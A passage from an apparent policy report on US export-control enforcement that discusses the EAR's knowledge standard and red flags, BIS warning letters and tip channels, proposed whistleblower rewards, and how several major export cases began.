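A sales manager who stops asking questions at this point and takes the order would be self-blinding, which the third step forbids. BIS gives the example of a firm that has its sales staff tell customers not to discuss the end use or the destination. Such a policy would not protect the firm from liability, and BIS would usually count it as an aggravating factor in an enforcement case. BIS repeated the warning in a 2025 policy statement on chips for training AI, which is summarised in the law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding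 AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*.

The fourth step is to make sure that what employees know reaches a responsible senior official. The buyer's engineer once phoned the manufacturer's technician to ask whether a different company could use the warranty. The technician didn't think the question mattered and told nobody. BIS can treat an employee's knowledge as the company's, so the manufacturer needs a procedure for collecting such information. A company without one may be self-blinding even if nobody intended to hide anything.

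The official then reassesses the order. The fire explains the change of address, and the official is satisfied that the warehouse is only temporarily replacing the storeroom, which resolves that red flag. BIS itself used a fire as an example of an innocent reason for changing a delivery. But the refusal of installation still looks odd. The buyer wants four times as many spares as it has gauges in use, and the warranty question suggests that some of them are for somebody else. Perhaps the buyer plans to resell them to other food companies, but it has not said so.

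Since the official still has doubts, the manufacturer must either drop the sale or send BIS all the relevant information, normally in a licence application, and wait. Kawasaki and colleagues also mention asking BIS for an advisory opinion and notifying its enforcement office. A manufacturer that cancels the order does not have to tell BIS about the buyer. Even the 2004 proposal would only have encouraged it to report an attempted violation.

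Few companies seem to apply for licences they need because of what they know about an end use or end user. When BIS searched its records for the proposal, it found 149 businesses that had done so in 2003. The records do not show how many others dropped a sale.

### How an ignored red flag becomes knowledge

Shipping the gauges is legally risky because of how the EAR defines knowledge. A person knows about a circumstance if he or she has positive knowledge that it exists or is substantially certain to occur, or has "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". The government can infer this awareness from evidence that the person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning the facts. *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, by the law firm Steptoe, notes that BIS used the same "high probability" standard in its May 2025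 guidance.

If the manufacturer ships all 20 gauges and 16 of them turn up in a uranium enrichment plant, BIS could argue that the company knew enough to need a licence and exported without one, even though nobody there had read an e-mail about enrichment. The company's files show that it knew about the surplus, and its technician knew about the warranty call. BIS could argue that the company consciously disregarded these facts and was therefore aware of a high probability that the gauges were going to a prohibited use. If the sales manager had told the staff to stop asking questions, BIS could also argue that the company wilfully avoided the facts.

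The company would have a reasonable defence, because the facts in its files suggest resale more strongly than enrichment. Even a high probability that the buyer is lying does not establish a high probability that the goods are for a nuclear plant. The American Association of Exporters and Importers also argued in its 2004 comments that people who act out of ignorance, mistake or carelessness do not act knowingly. BIS says only that an exporter who proceeds despite an unexplained red flag runs the risk of having had knowledge.

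Morrison Foerster warns in *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* that ignoring a red flag about AI training could be enough for BIS to bring an enforcement action. A BIS official told companies in 2025 that the agency planned larger penalties where red flags were present or exporters had not done adequate checks, according to a law firm's account in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Chip Guidance Signals Aggressive Enforcement on the Way Law Firms Say* (2025).

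### The 2004 proposal

In October 2004 BIS proposed to redefine knowledge so that an exporter would know a fact if a reasonable person in the same situation would conclude that it was more likely than not true. BIS also wanted to remove the words "known to the person" from the passage about disregarding facts, and to make clear that it could infer knowledge in other ways. It proposed expanding the list of red flags from 12 to 23.

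In return, exporters would get a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability if they followed certain steps. An exporter would have to obtain any licence that the item or destination required, check the government's lists, and identify and resolve the red flags. Before shipping, it would have to report the red flags to BIS and explain how it had resolved them. BIS expected to answer most reports within 45 days. It could agree, ask for more information, tell the exporter to get a licence or say it needed more time. Even if BIS agreed, the exporter would lose the protection if it had withheld important information or thought a prohibited use was more likely than not.

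According to eWeek, Peter Lichtenbaum, the BIS official in charge of the proposal, told exporters that the safe harbour would assure them they were complying with a very complicated set of rules. BIS argued that the new definition would also help, because lawyers and businesses understood "more likely than not" better than "high probability". It said the change would make little practical difference, because careful companies already applied for a licence or gave up the sale if they thought a problem was more likely than not.

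Most commenters who addressed the definition did not believe the two phrases meant the same thing. David Kirby of CustomsPoint wrote that most people would take "more likely than not" to mean a probability of at least 51%, and "high probability" to mean perhaps 80% or more. The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, which represents small firms within the government, cited court decisions that treated the phrases as different standards of proof. It warned that small companies could be liable for sales that had been lawful under the old definition.

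The "reasonable person" test was also controversial. The Industry Coalition on Technology Transfer said that BIS had taken the existing definition from a 1988 amendment to the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials. Under that law, mere negligence did not count as knowledge. The coalition argued that the new test would treat an exporter's failure to notice something as knowledge of it.

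Sun was more sympathetic to the test but doubted that a large company could behave like a reasonable person. Its employees in 90 or more countries might hold information about the same customer, including some they had collected for marketing and never connected with a particular order. The company would have to gather all of this before it could decide what it "knew".

The critics were right that the new wording broadened the definition of knowledge. An exporter who thinks there is a 60% chance that a buyer is supplying a weapons programme would clearly have knowledge under the new wording, but might not under the old. BIS may also have been right that a careful company would stop the sale under either wording, but the critics were worried about what BIS could punish them for.

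Exporters had asked for a safe harbour, but they disliked this one. The National Council on International Trade Development said that companies often had to decide on a sale within hours or days and could not wait 45 days for an answer that might be a request for more time. An exporter could not apply for a licence while BIS considered its report. As with "is informed" letters, a warning to one company would not have stopped its competitors. At a meeting of a BIS advisory committee in March 2005, the consultant Maarten Sengers said that exporters already had a safe harbour, which was to "get a license".

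Several industry groups wanted a simpler arrangement for low-level goods. An exporter who had checked the customer against the government's lists would not have to inquire further or report anything to BIS, and would be safe from penalties unless it actually knew of a problem. This would have saved a great deal of work on products like computer cables, which the Industry Coalition on Technology Transfer cited as an example of goods that buyers could easily get elsewhere.

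But the arrangement would have removed the duty to investigate red flags for many of the goods that catch-all controls are meant to cover. According to ST&R, BIS says that nuclear and missile organisations have sought vacuum pumps, power supplies, spectrometers and other items that are unlisted or only lightly controlled. A seller of vacuum pumps could have ignored a buyer's evasive answers as long as the buyer's name was not on a list. This would have been a serious gap because smugglers change names easily.

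BIS withdrew the whole proposal in October 2006. It had received 18 comments, nine of them from associations, according to its *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2006). After considering them, it concluded that the proposal would neither clarify exporters' responsibilities nor make the regulations more effective. BIS kept the "high probability" definition. The original 12 red flags are still at the top of its list, but later additions have made the list longer than the one exporters objected to.

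The safe harbour came up again in the debate over the Affiliates Rule. In November 2025 USCBC asked BIS to apply the ownership restrictions only to exporters who know about the listed owner, and to protect exporters who have made commercially reasonable checks. Under this proposal, exporters could rely on the results of their checks for 365 days. This safe harbour would be easier to use than the 2004 version if exporters did not have to wait for BIS to approve each sale, but BIS would still have to decide how much checking is reasonable in a country where companies do not publish their owners.

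## How warnings and tips pass between government and sellers

An exporter can search the public lists, question the buyer and check its own files, but it cannot see foreign customs records, intelligence reports or the buyer's orders with other companies. BIS can see some of these and has several ways to warn sellers about what it finds. Sellers can also report suspicious buyers to BIS, although American law mostly does not require it.

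### Four kinds of warning

BIS (2024) described four instruments in guidance to industry: the supplier-list letter, the Project Guardian request, the red-flag letter and the "is informed" letter. BIS sends them to individual companies or universities, often about buyers who are not on any public list. They differ mainly in how much BIS claims to know about the buyer and how much the recipient can decide for itself.

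In a supplier-list letter, BIS names foreign companies that may be diverting goods, whether or not the recipient has ever dealt with them. In March 2024, for example, it began sending out the names of companies that, according to commercial trade data, were diverting goods on the Common High Priority List to Russia. The priority list covers 50 categories of goods that Russia wants for its weapons programmes, and BIS drew it up with the EU, Japan and Britain.

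Suppose the manufacturer of the vacuum gauges finds its Malaysian customer in such a letter. It must check the order closely for the usual red flags, and BIS generally includes some advice on what to look for. The manufacturer must resolve any red flags before shipping, but if it finds none, the guidance seems to let it go ahead. However, BIS also says in the same guidance that a company with a list of likely violators should find "affirmative information" that a listed party has stopped. A cautious exporter would therefore treat a name in a supplier-list letter as a red flag in itself.

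In a Project Guardian request, BIS asks a company to watch for a particular buyer or for enquiries about a particular item. If BIS heard that someone was trying to buy a certain model of gauge for an enrichment plant, it could ask the manufacturer to watch for unusual enquiries about it. A company that receives such an enquiry should refuse the order, or at least put it on hold, and contact its local Export Enforcement office. The request therefore both warns the seller and helps BIS collect information.

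BIS sends a company a red-flag letter when one of its customers may have illegally passed on the same type of item that the company sold it. *Enforcement, Compliance, Regulatory Efforts Reflect Expanded Role for BIS*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (ST&R), describes letters about customers that customs data showed were still exporting to Russia. Before filling another order, the company has to investigate the customer and resolve the red flag. BIS also wants it to keep detailed records of what it learned, how it checked the information and why it decided to proceed. If it cannot resolve the red flag, it must drop the sale or apply for a licence.

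This can be very hard to do because the seller doesn't have the customs data, and a customer who has been diverting goods will presumably sign whatever assurance the seller asks for. An honest customer cannot easily prove that it is not diverting anything. Many companies would probably give up the customer, which is sensible if BIS is right but loses them legitimate business if the data are wrong.

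### What happens to a company that ignores a warning

BIS treats a Project Guardian request or a red-flag letter as notice of a high probability that a violation may occur. Under the EAR, awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge, so a company that ships anyway will find it difficult to argue later that it did not know of a problem. BIS also says it will count the decision to proceed as an aggravating factor when it sets a penalty.

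The company might still have a defence. According to the guidance, BIS sends a red-flag letter when a customer "may have" broken the rules, which is weaker than a high probability that it did. But the company would have to argue this after BIS had opened a case. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that BIS is reluctant to impose civil penalties without evidence of positive knowledge, which would be much easier to find with a letter in the company's files.

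An "is informed" letter creates a licence requirement, so it is not open to this kind of argument. BIS specifies the items or activities the letter covers, how to apply for a licence and how officials will review applications. Shipping without a licence carries the same civil or criminal penalties as breaking any other licence requirement.

A company that gives BIS information in response to a Project Guardian request can earn some credit in a later enforcement case, even one about unrelated conduct.

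Private letters warn only the sellers who receive them, and a diverter who loses one supplier can try another. BIS therefore also recommends the public website of the Trade Integrity Project, run by the UK-based Open-Source Centre. The site uses trade data to identify companies outside Russia that have shipped high-priority goods there since 2023. Any exporter can search the site, but the listed companies can also search it and find out that they have been identified.

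### Visits to companies and universities

Government agents also visit sellers. Under Project Shield America, which began in 2001, agents from Homeland Security Investigations explain export law to makers of sensitive technology and ask them to report suspicious enquiries. BIS and the FBI make similar visits. In Japan, police officers visit companies and universities to describe how foreign agents have tried to obtain technology. These visits give sales staff a contact to call and examples that no published list contains.

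The number of visits is hard to determine. BIS's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) reports more than 3,000 "outreach, liaison, and direct-action activities" in the last fiscal year, but this total combines talks to companies with other work, so it doesn't show how many sellers BIS reached. BIS says these activities prevented the diversion of critical technology, but doesn't explain how it knows.

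BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 gives figures for some other contacts, but not for outreach visits or the four instruments. BIS's exporter service answered 35,516 phone and e-mail enquiries, 4,755 more than the year before. BIS also completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, in which officials verify the foreign parties to a transaction or what has happened to the goods. All but 54 took place after shipment, so they are more useful for warning about a customer's next order than for stopping the first one. The report also counts 455 "warning letters", but BIS sends these to companies about their own possible violations.

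Some sellers have probably never met an export agent. In Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025), a former BIS agent said that most field offices had about 10 to 12 agents covering several states. He expected a larger budget to bring visits to smaller companies that had had no contact with BIS. Outreach may have declined since then. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's review, found that BIS's public engagement on export controls had fallen, and attributed this partly to staff turnover and a long government shutdown.

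With so few agents, it matters whom they visit. GAO's *Export Controls* (2022), a report by Congress's audit office, examined how three agencies chose which universities to visit. A university laboratory can break export rules without shipping anything, because American law treats the release of certain sensitive information to a foreign person inside the United States as an export. GAO found that the Commerce Department had not analysed which universities were most at risk or identified any factors for doing so. The Department of Homeland Security had ranked about 150 universities and the FBI had sent information to all its field offices, but each relied on a single risk factor.

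The agencies accepted and later carried out all eight of GAO's recommendations. Commerce chose three risk factors, picked 20 universities and gave each university a dedicated agent. In September 2024 it also set up a yearly review of the factors. According to Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), a law firm, the programme has since grown to 40 universities. FBI officials now meet four academic associations twice a year to discuss risks. These changes should improve the choice of universities that agents visit, but GAO's review covered how the agencies made that choice and doesn't show whether the visits led anyone to report a suspicious approach.

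### Sending BIS a tip

A seller who wants to report a buyer can call a BIS hotline or submit the online *Confidential Enforcement Lead/Tip Form*. On the form, BIS asks for the names of the people and companies involved and whether the sender has told any other agency. The sender can also attach documents. BIS says on the form that it "relies heavily" on businesses to learn of possible violations.

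The sender can stay anonymous, but BIS warns that it may not be able to investigate an anonymous tip that lacks detail. A sender who gives a name can ask BIS to limit who sees it within the agency. Whether or not the sender asks for this, BIS keeps the name from the public, and the information is generally exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act.

For the gauge manufacturer, the useful details would be the change of address, the 16 spare gauges and the call about the warranty. None of these proves a violation, but another manufacturer may have reported the same warehouse, and only BIS could connect the two reports.

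The best available figure for how often people report is an estimate, in a Federal Register (2026) notice, that 660 respondents a year will each spend 2 hours and 50 minutes on a report. BIS repeated the figure in *Reporting of Violations of the Export Administration Regulations* (2026), published in May. The figure exists because federal agencies must estimate the paperwork they ask of the public, and it is not a count of supplier tips.

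The estimate includes both companies that disclose their own violations and people who report somebody else, and BIS does not say how many belong to each group. Reports about somebody else may also come from competitors or former employees, not only from suppliers. The online form has a different paperwork number from the one in the notices, so BIS may be counting some tips elsewhere. The number of American suppliers who report a suspicious buyer in a typical year could be a few hundred or much lower.

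Both notices describe the reports as voluntary. BIS plans to add questions to the online form so it can sort tips more quickly, which suggests that current tips often leave out information its agents need.

### What a seller gains by reporting

A company that reports a buyer loses a customer, unless it has already turned the buyer away. It may also have to answer an agent's questions, and if it has sold to the buyer before, it may draw attention to its own past exports. BIS has tried to offer companies something in return for reporting.

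Baker McKenzie's *BIS Updates Policy to Incentivize Voluntary Self-Disclosures of Significant EAR Violations* describes an April 2023 memorandum in which Matthew Axelrod, then the head of export enforcement, promised credit for tips about other people's violations. Torres (2023) explains in *BIS to Industry* that BIS treats past tips that led to action against somebody else as "exceptional cooperation", which can reduce a company's penalty. The company keeps this credit until it faces a penalty itself.

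The memorandum was stricter about a company's own conduct. If a company's compliance staff find a significant violation and the company decides not to disclose it, BIS will treat that decision as an aggravating factor. There is no such threat for a company that notices a suspicious buyer and does not report it.

The credit is worth most to companies that think they might break the rules. A small manufacturer that has never had a problem with BIS has little use for a discount on a future penalty. Torres thought the government's approach might give companies enough reason to report others, but left the question open. The credit's value also depends on the size of the penalties. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026), Peters, the current head of export enforcement, told Congress that the maximum civil penalty was too low. He put it at twice the value of the transaction or about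 $374,000, whichever is higher. But a large exporter can still save a lot of money, since the maximum came to $252 million for Applied Materials, which makes chip-making equipment.

Cash rewards would appeal to a different group, mainly employees. BIS already has some authority to pay them, because the budget language it proposed for 2026 lets it spend money on "awards of compensation to informers". But a potential informer cannot tell from this phrase how much BIS would pay for a tip, or whether it would pay at all. Torres notes that the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, has its own reward programme, which may cover an export tip if the case also involves economic sanctions.

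Congress has been considering a dedicated whistleblower programme. In July 2025 a Senate committee asked the Commerce Department to outline one (Export Compliance Daily, *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program Eyes BIS Budget Increase*, 2025). The Senate went further in May 2026 and unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). The bill was still pending in the House on June 11 (whistleblower.law, a law firm post, *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap*, 2026).

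Under the bill, a person whose original information led to a successful case would receive between 10% and 30% of the fines BIS collected. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report and update the whistleblower every 30 days during the investigation. The bill would also bar employers from dismissing or harassing employees for lawfully reporting a violation.

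IAPS's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a policy institute's brief in favour of the bill, compares it with the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which has helped bring in over $6 billion in penalties in a decade. The comparison is encouraging for cases against large exporters, who have money and can't easily disappear, but less so for cases against front companies. Someone whose tip lets the authorities seize a parcel or send a smuggler to prison earns nothing if nobody pays a fine. Setra's tip about the gauges for Iran would probably not have qualified for a reward.

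The bill would do more for employees who think their own company is ignoring a problem. In arguing for the programme, Lawfare cites the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. TSMC reported a violation to the US authorities only after TechInsights, an outside research firm, found that a Huawei chip appeared to have come from TSMC's factories. By then millions of chips had gone to China. A reward might have prompted an earlier report, but only if someone inside TSMC had noticed the violation.

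### Where reporting is compulsory

One part of the EAR already requires exporters to report certain customer requests. An American company asked to take part in certain foreign boycotts, for example by certifying that its goods contain nothing from Israel, generally has to report the request to BIS even if it refuses. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg note that BIS changed the reporting form to require the name of the party making the request, then published a list of those names. BIS can therefore run a system in which sellers must name their buyers. The system is easier to run because a boycott request is usually written into a contract or an order, so an employee can recognise one without judging whether the customer is lying.

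Other industries have to report suspicions. The table compares their rules with those for American exporters. EU exporters have a limited duty to notify under the catch-all rules.

| Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exporter with a suspicious buyer | None; reporting is voluntary | None | BIS |
| US bank | A transaction of at least $5,000 that the bank has reason to suspect involves crime or has no lawful purpose | 30 days, or up to 60 if the bank has not identified a suspect | FinCEN |
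| EU seller of chemicals that can be used in explosives | Reasonable grounds to suspect that the buyer intends to make explosives illegally | 24 hours | National contact point |
| US maker or distributor of controlled drugs | An order of unusual size, frequency or pattern | On discovering the order | Drug Enforcement Administration |

#### Banks

Banks and other financial firms sent FinCEN about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023. They are not allowed to tell the customer about a report, and the law protects them if the customer sues.

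In June 2022 FinCEN and BIS jointly asked banks to look for and report payments linked to attempts to evade the export controls on Russia, and to include a particular phrase in their reports so that analysts could find them. In a May 2023 supplement they added warning signs, such as a company that traded in high-priority goods, had opened after the invasion of Ukraine and was based in a country that had not joined the controls. In November 2023 the two agencies extended the request to evasion of export controls anywhere in the world.

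A bank usually cannot tell what a gauge will be used for, but it can see when a company opened its account and who pays it. FinCEN later analysed 333 reports from the first year or so, which described nearly $1 billion in suspicious transactions. These were fewer than one in 10,000 of the reports that financial firms filed over the period, so analysts would have had great difficulty finding them without the special phrase that marked them. BIS officials have said that such reports gave them new leads and helped existing investigations.

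Banks have long complained that they file many reports nobody uses. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed 19 institutions and announced in 2018 that a median of about 4% of their reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. The group wants lighter rules, and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank, so the true share of useful reports is probably higher. Still, a bank risks a penalty if it fails to report and very little if it reports too much, so most banks will report more.

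#### Explosives

Regulation 2019/1148 sets the EU's current rules on explosives precursors, the ordinary chemicals from which people can make bombs. A seller has to consider signs such as whether the customer seems unfamiliar with the product, wants an unusual quantity or refuses to show identification. Sellers and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions, including attempted purchases that the seller refuses. By contrast, an exporter who cancels a suspicious order may have nothing to notify under the EU's catch-all rule. Member states must give the European Commission a yearly count of the reports about precursors.

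The short deadline makes sense, since somebody who buys the ingredients for a bomb may use them within days. But a quick report only helps if someone acts on it. Before Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway in July 2011, Norwegian customs had given the security service a list of people who had bought from a Polish chemical supplier. His name was on the list, but the service had not followed it up. That warning came from customs, before the EU rule existed, but a shopkeeper's report could be overlooked in the same way.

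#### Controlled drugs

Drug distributors most closely resemble exporters, because they sell physical goods and can compare each order with a customer's past purchases. They must report a suspicious order to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), and they must not ship it unless their own enquiries remove the suspicion. American exporters have a similar duty to resolve red flags or stop the sale, but they do not have to report the order.

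The rule was in force throughout the American opioid epidemic, but distributors often ignored it. According to the Justice Department, McKesson, one of the largest distributors, processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs in Colorado between 2008 and 2013 and reported 16 of them as suspicious. In 2017 it agreed to pay $150 million to settle claims about its reporting nationwide.

The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2019 that the DEA's central database contained reports from only eight of roughly 1,400 manufacturers and distributors. Others had sent their reports to local offices, so analysts at headquarters could not easily see when several distributors had reported the same pharmacy. Congress had already ordered the DEA to set up a central database for all the reports.

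### Would a duty to report help?

The history of the drug rule shows that companies may not file reports even when the law requires them to. The government also has to check whether they do and punish those that don't, and the banks' experience suggests that companies will then report almost anything. Exporters would have particular reason to over-report, because a new foreign customer has no earlier orders to compare with the first one, as a pharmacy does, and most odd enquiries come from innocent buyers.

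A duty to report could still be useful when a seller has strong evidence and does not intend to make the sale. At present, that seller can delete the e-mail about the enrichment plant, and the buyer may try a competitor next. A narrow rule could, for example, require a report only when a company refuses an order because it cannot resolve a red flag. But some companies might then look less hard for red flags, because finding one could mean more paperwork. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved an even narrower duty, for makers of advanced chips that have credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

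Any new reporting duty would also require people to read the reports. In its 2026 budget request, BIS put its agents' average workload at 26 cases and 19 leads each, though it gave the figure as 23 cases later in the document. Either number is far above the 6 to 10 cases that BIS gives for FBI and Homeland Security agents who do similar work. BIS had about 150 criminal investigators at the time. If a reporting duty produced 10,000 reports a year, far fewer than banks file, each investigator would receive about 67.

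Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told Congress in July that his enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. He asked for money to expand the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, the request includes 290 more agents and 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases.

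It is less clear how much of the money would go towards helping sellers notice suspicious buyers. Peters said new resources would allow more outreach to businesses. *More Guards, No Guides*, the law firm Sheppard Mullin's analysis of the 2027 request, found nothing in BIS's statement about expanding outreach or guidance for exporters.

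## How often a supplier's tip began a major case

No US enforcement agency appears to publish a breakdown of export cases by what first alerted investigators. Summaries of individual cases help only a little, because prosecutors usually describe what the defendant did but not how it was discovered. In a set of 20 well-known cases, suppliers' reports began at least two, or 10%. If suppliers also began every case whose origin is not public, the figure would be 70%, but that is almost certainly too high because the accused was the seller in most of those cases.

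### What the agencies count

In its annual report for fiscal year 2025, BIS reported 65 criminal convictions, 53 administrative enforcement actions, 705 detentions and 232 seizures. Its summary of this work does not break down the cases by the source of the first lead.

A single percentage would also be hard to interpret because BIS investigates many kinds of crime. The year's convictions included a man who ran an unlicensed money-transfer business for enterprises in Russia, another who filed false papers for a stolen-car smuggling operation, and people who sent guns to Mexico. A maker of vacuum gauges could not have reported any of them. Including such cases would lower the share that began with supplier tips, regardless of how alert suppliers were.

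A 2012 GAO review found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and BIS's Office of Export Enforcement measured their success in export enforcement by counting arrests, indictments and convictions. From fiscal year 2006 to 2010, ICE recorded 859 convictions and the BIS office recorded 156, though some cases probably appear in both totals. GAO worried that these measures could encourage agents to pursue less significant cases to improve their numbers. The counts also don't show whether a case started with a company's tip, a customs inspection or an intelligence report. Each agency kept its own data, so it would have been hard to combine their files to find out.

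According to GAO, one common route to an investigation was a customs seizure. Customs officials said they referred most export seizures to ICE and that a number of these referrals led to investigations. But almost 3 million shipments were leaving the country each month, and customs had about 660 officers for outbound work, whom it could reassign at any time.

A more recent audit covers the export controls on Russia and Belarus. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), BIS opened 290 cases in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, of which only seven had closed. Cases generally take four to five years, so the auditors dropped their plan to assess how BIS prosecuted violations. They did not say how the 290 cases began.

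The auditors did look at end-use checks on foreign buyers. BIS carried out 676 checks related to Russia or Belarus in those two years and rated 38 unfavourable, meaning that officials found signs of diversion or another violation. Of these, 31 were linked to an investigative lead. Some of those leads may have existed before the check, because BIS staff have to open one after an unfavourable check only if there isn't one already. The original suspicion in those cases may have come from another source, possibly a supplier.

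An earlier review by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General (2003) recommended that BIS plan its outreach to exporters more strategically and coordinate better with customs, the FBI and the CIA. The published summary has no figures on where cases came from. BIS's Office of Export Enforcement has said only that its investigations start with information from "a variety of sources".

In *How Does the Government Learn About Export Violations?*, the trade lawyer Thomas McVey (2021) gives a longer list of sources, including competitors, parties to a lawsuit or commercial dispute, investigations of other companies, government visits and end-use checks. He calls disgruntled employees "a surprisingly common source" but gives no numbers. His list omits suppliers who report suspicious buyers, perhaps because he was writing for companies worried about their own violations.

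Researchers outside government have mostly reconstructed individual schemes. These case studies can be very informative, and they are how Setra's tip about the gauges for Iran became part of the literature. But researchers choose schemes that are interesting or well documented, so their work also can't show what percentage of major cases began with a supplier's tip.

### The photoresist order

The clearest American example of a supplier's tip involves photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical that chipmakers use to print circuit patterns on silicon. On October 25, 2018, the National Targeting Center at US Customs and Border Protection alerted a Commerce Department agent to a 58-gallon shipment. The chemical came from a manufacturer in Rhode Island and was going to the Nanjing Electronic Devices Institute (NEDI), which is state-owned and develops components for Chinese air defence and other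 military systems.

NEDI was on a US government list of companies that American firms could not supply. According to the Justice Department's *California-Based Company, Company President and Employee Indicted in Alleged Scheme*, the authorities halted the photoresist shipment, agents told the manufacturer that NEDI was on the list, and the shipment went back to Rhode Island.

Several days later the manufacturer got a call from Tao Jiang, the president of Broad Tech System, an electronics distributor in California. He wanted 94 gallons of photoresist. Jiang and one of his engineers, Bohr Winn-Shih, later said the order was for NTESY, another company in Nanjing. They added developer to the order, the chemical that brings out the printed pattern.

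The manufacturer told Commerce agents that it found the request suspicious because it had never done business with Broad Tech, 94 gallons was a large quantity, and the call had come just days after the recall of the NEDI shipment. The first two reasons could apply to any promising new customer. The third was much stronger, but the manufacturer had it only because customs had stopped the earlier shipment. If Jiang had called a different supplier, it would have seen only a large order from a new customer.

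The order went ahead, and in January 2019 Broad Tech gave a freight forwarder false information about who would receive 58 gallons of photoresist. In May it did the same for another 36 gallons and 131 units of developer. The two quantities of photoresist add up to the 94 gallons Jiang had asked for, and the first matches the shipment that customs had stopped. The forwarder believed Broad Tech and filed export documents naming NTESY as the recipient.

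On January 29, 2019, Broad Tech received $65,984 for the first 58 gallons. The payment was supposedly from NTESY, but records showed it came from an account NEDI controlled.

The Justice Department does not give the date of the manufacturer's report, but the reasons for it suggest that it came soon after Jiang's call. If so, agents probably knew about the order while Broad Tech was preparing the false paperwork. That would have helped them a great deal, because a false export filing and a traceable payment are much better evidence than an odd phone call. If the manufacturer had simply refused the order, it would have kept its photoresist from NEDI, but there might have been nothing to prosecute.

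Jiang and Broad Tech pleaded guilty in January 2023. According to the Justice Department's *California-Based Company, Company President Sentenced in Scheme*, Jiang received a year of probation, a $5,500 fine and 100 hours of community service, while the company received a year of probation and a $120,000 fine. Winn-Shih had already been sentenced to a year of probation in 2021.

It is debatable whether this case began with a supplier. Customs provided the first lead about NEDI's attempt to buy photoresist, and the manufacturer does not seem to have known that NEDI was on the list until agents told it. However, the manufacturer apparently provided the first lead about Jiang, a disguised buyer, within about a week of the NEDI attempt.

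### Spark gaps and centrifuges

Two famous nuclear cases began in other ways. Asher Karni, a South African businessman, exported American triggered spark gaps to Pakistan. Hospitals use these fast electrical switches in machines that break up kidney stones, but the switches can also detonate nuclear weapons. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Major Cases List* (2006), Karni's customer, Humayan Khan of Islamabad, falsely indicated that the spark gaps were for medical use. Karni pleaded guilty and was sentenced in August 2005 to three years in prison.

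The list does not include how the case began. According to accounts based on the court papers, an anonymous informant in South Africa told American officials about the order in 2003. The manufacturer, PerkinElmer, then cooperated with the investigation and supplied disabled spark gaps, which agents tracked to Pakistan. PerkinElmer's help was important, but a count of first leads would leave it out. Other cases may also have depended on a supplier who began helping after someone else had alerted the authorities.

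A.Q. Khan, who was not Karni's customer, was a Pakistani metallurgist whose network sold uranium enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. American and British intelligence agencies had penetrated the network by the early 2000s. In October 2003 the authorities diverted a Libya-bound ship, the BBC China, to an Italian port and found centrifuge parts from a factory in Malaysia. The factory's owner said it had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. A tip from the owner was unlikely whether or not this was true, since it would have had either no suspicion to report or a good reason to keep quiet.

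Intelligence best describes what exposed the Khan network, but that label oversimplifies a case this large. Khan and his associates bought from companies in many countries over decades, and some of those companies may well have warned their own governments.

### A company that reported a scheme

A supplier can also go to the authorities about a scheme that involves its own staff. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe an American biochemical company that sold products at a deep discount to a buyer who falsely claimed to work with a biology laboratory at a large Florida university. When the products reached the university, a stockroom employee passed them to the buyer, who repackaged them and sent them to China with false statements about their value and contents.

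The scheme ran from at least July 2016 to at least May 2023, and the discounts and other benefits came to more than $4.9 million. A check of the name and address would have found nothing wrong, because the university was real and the goods were going to a real stockroom. Like Chitron's suppliers, the company appeared to be making a domestic sale.

The buyer and a person who had helped him place the orders pleaded guilty to wire fraud conspiracy. The Justice Department declined to prosecute the company, citing the company's early decision to cooperate. It was the first time the department's National Security Division had done so under its policy on corporate disclosures. Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, said a business that finds crime "within its ranks" does much better to report it than to wait for the government.

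Her comment implies that the company's report came first, although this is not quite explicit in the law firm's account. It also suggests that the report was a disclosure rather than a supplier tip in the strict sense, because the problem extended into the company's own organisation. But the buyer had also deceived the company, and its report helped to convict him. The two kinds of report are harder to tell apart in practice than in the rules.

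### Twenty major cases

Eight of the cases in the table come from the 2006 list of major cases, and five come from *Export Enforcement Actions*, Export Compliance Daily's round-up of cases from early 2023. Three are cases that BIS called landmarks in its latest annual report. The other four are the Khan network, the biochemical company and the two schemes to send pressure gauges to Iran.

The "first lead" is the earliest publicly known thing that drew the authorities' attention to the people later accused or to their scheme. "Not stated" means the case summaries don't include it. Fuller court records might show the first lead in some of these cases.

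| Case | Goods and destination | First lead |
|---|---|---|
| A.Q. Khan network | Enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea | Intelligence |
| Asher Karni | Spark gaps to Pakistan | Anonymous informant, possibly an insider |
| Fiber Materials | Equipment for making missile parts to India | Not stated |
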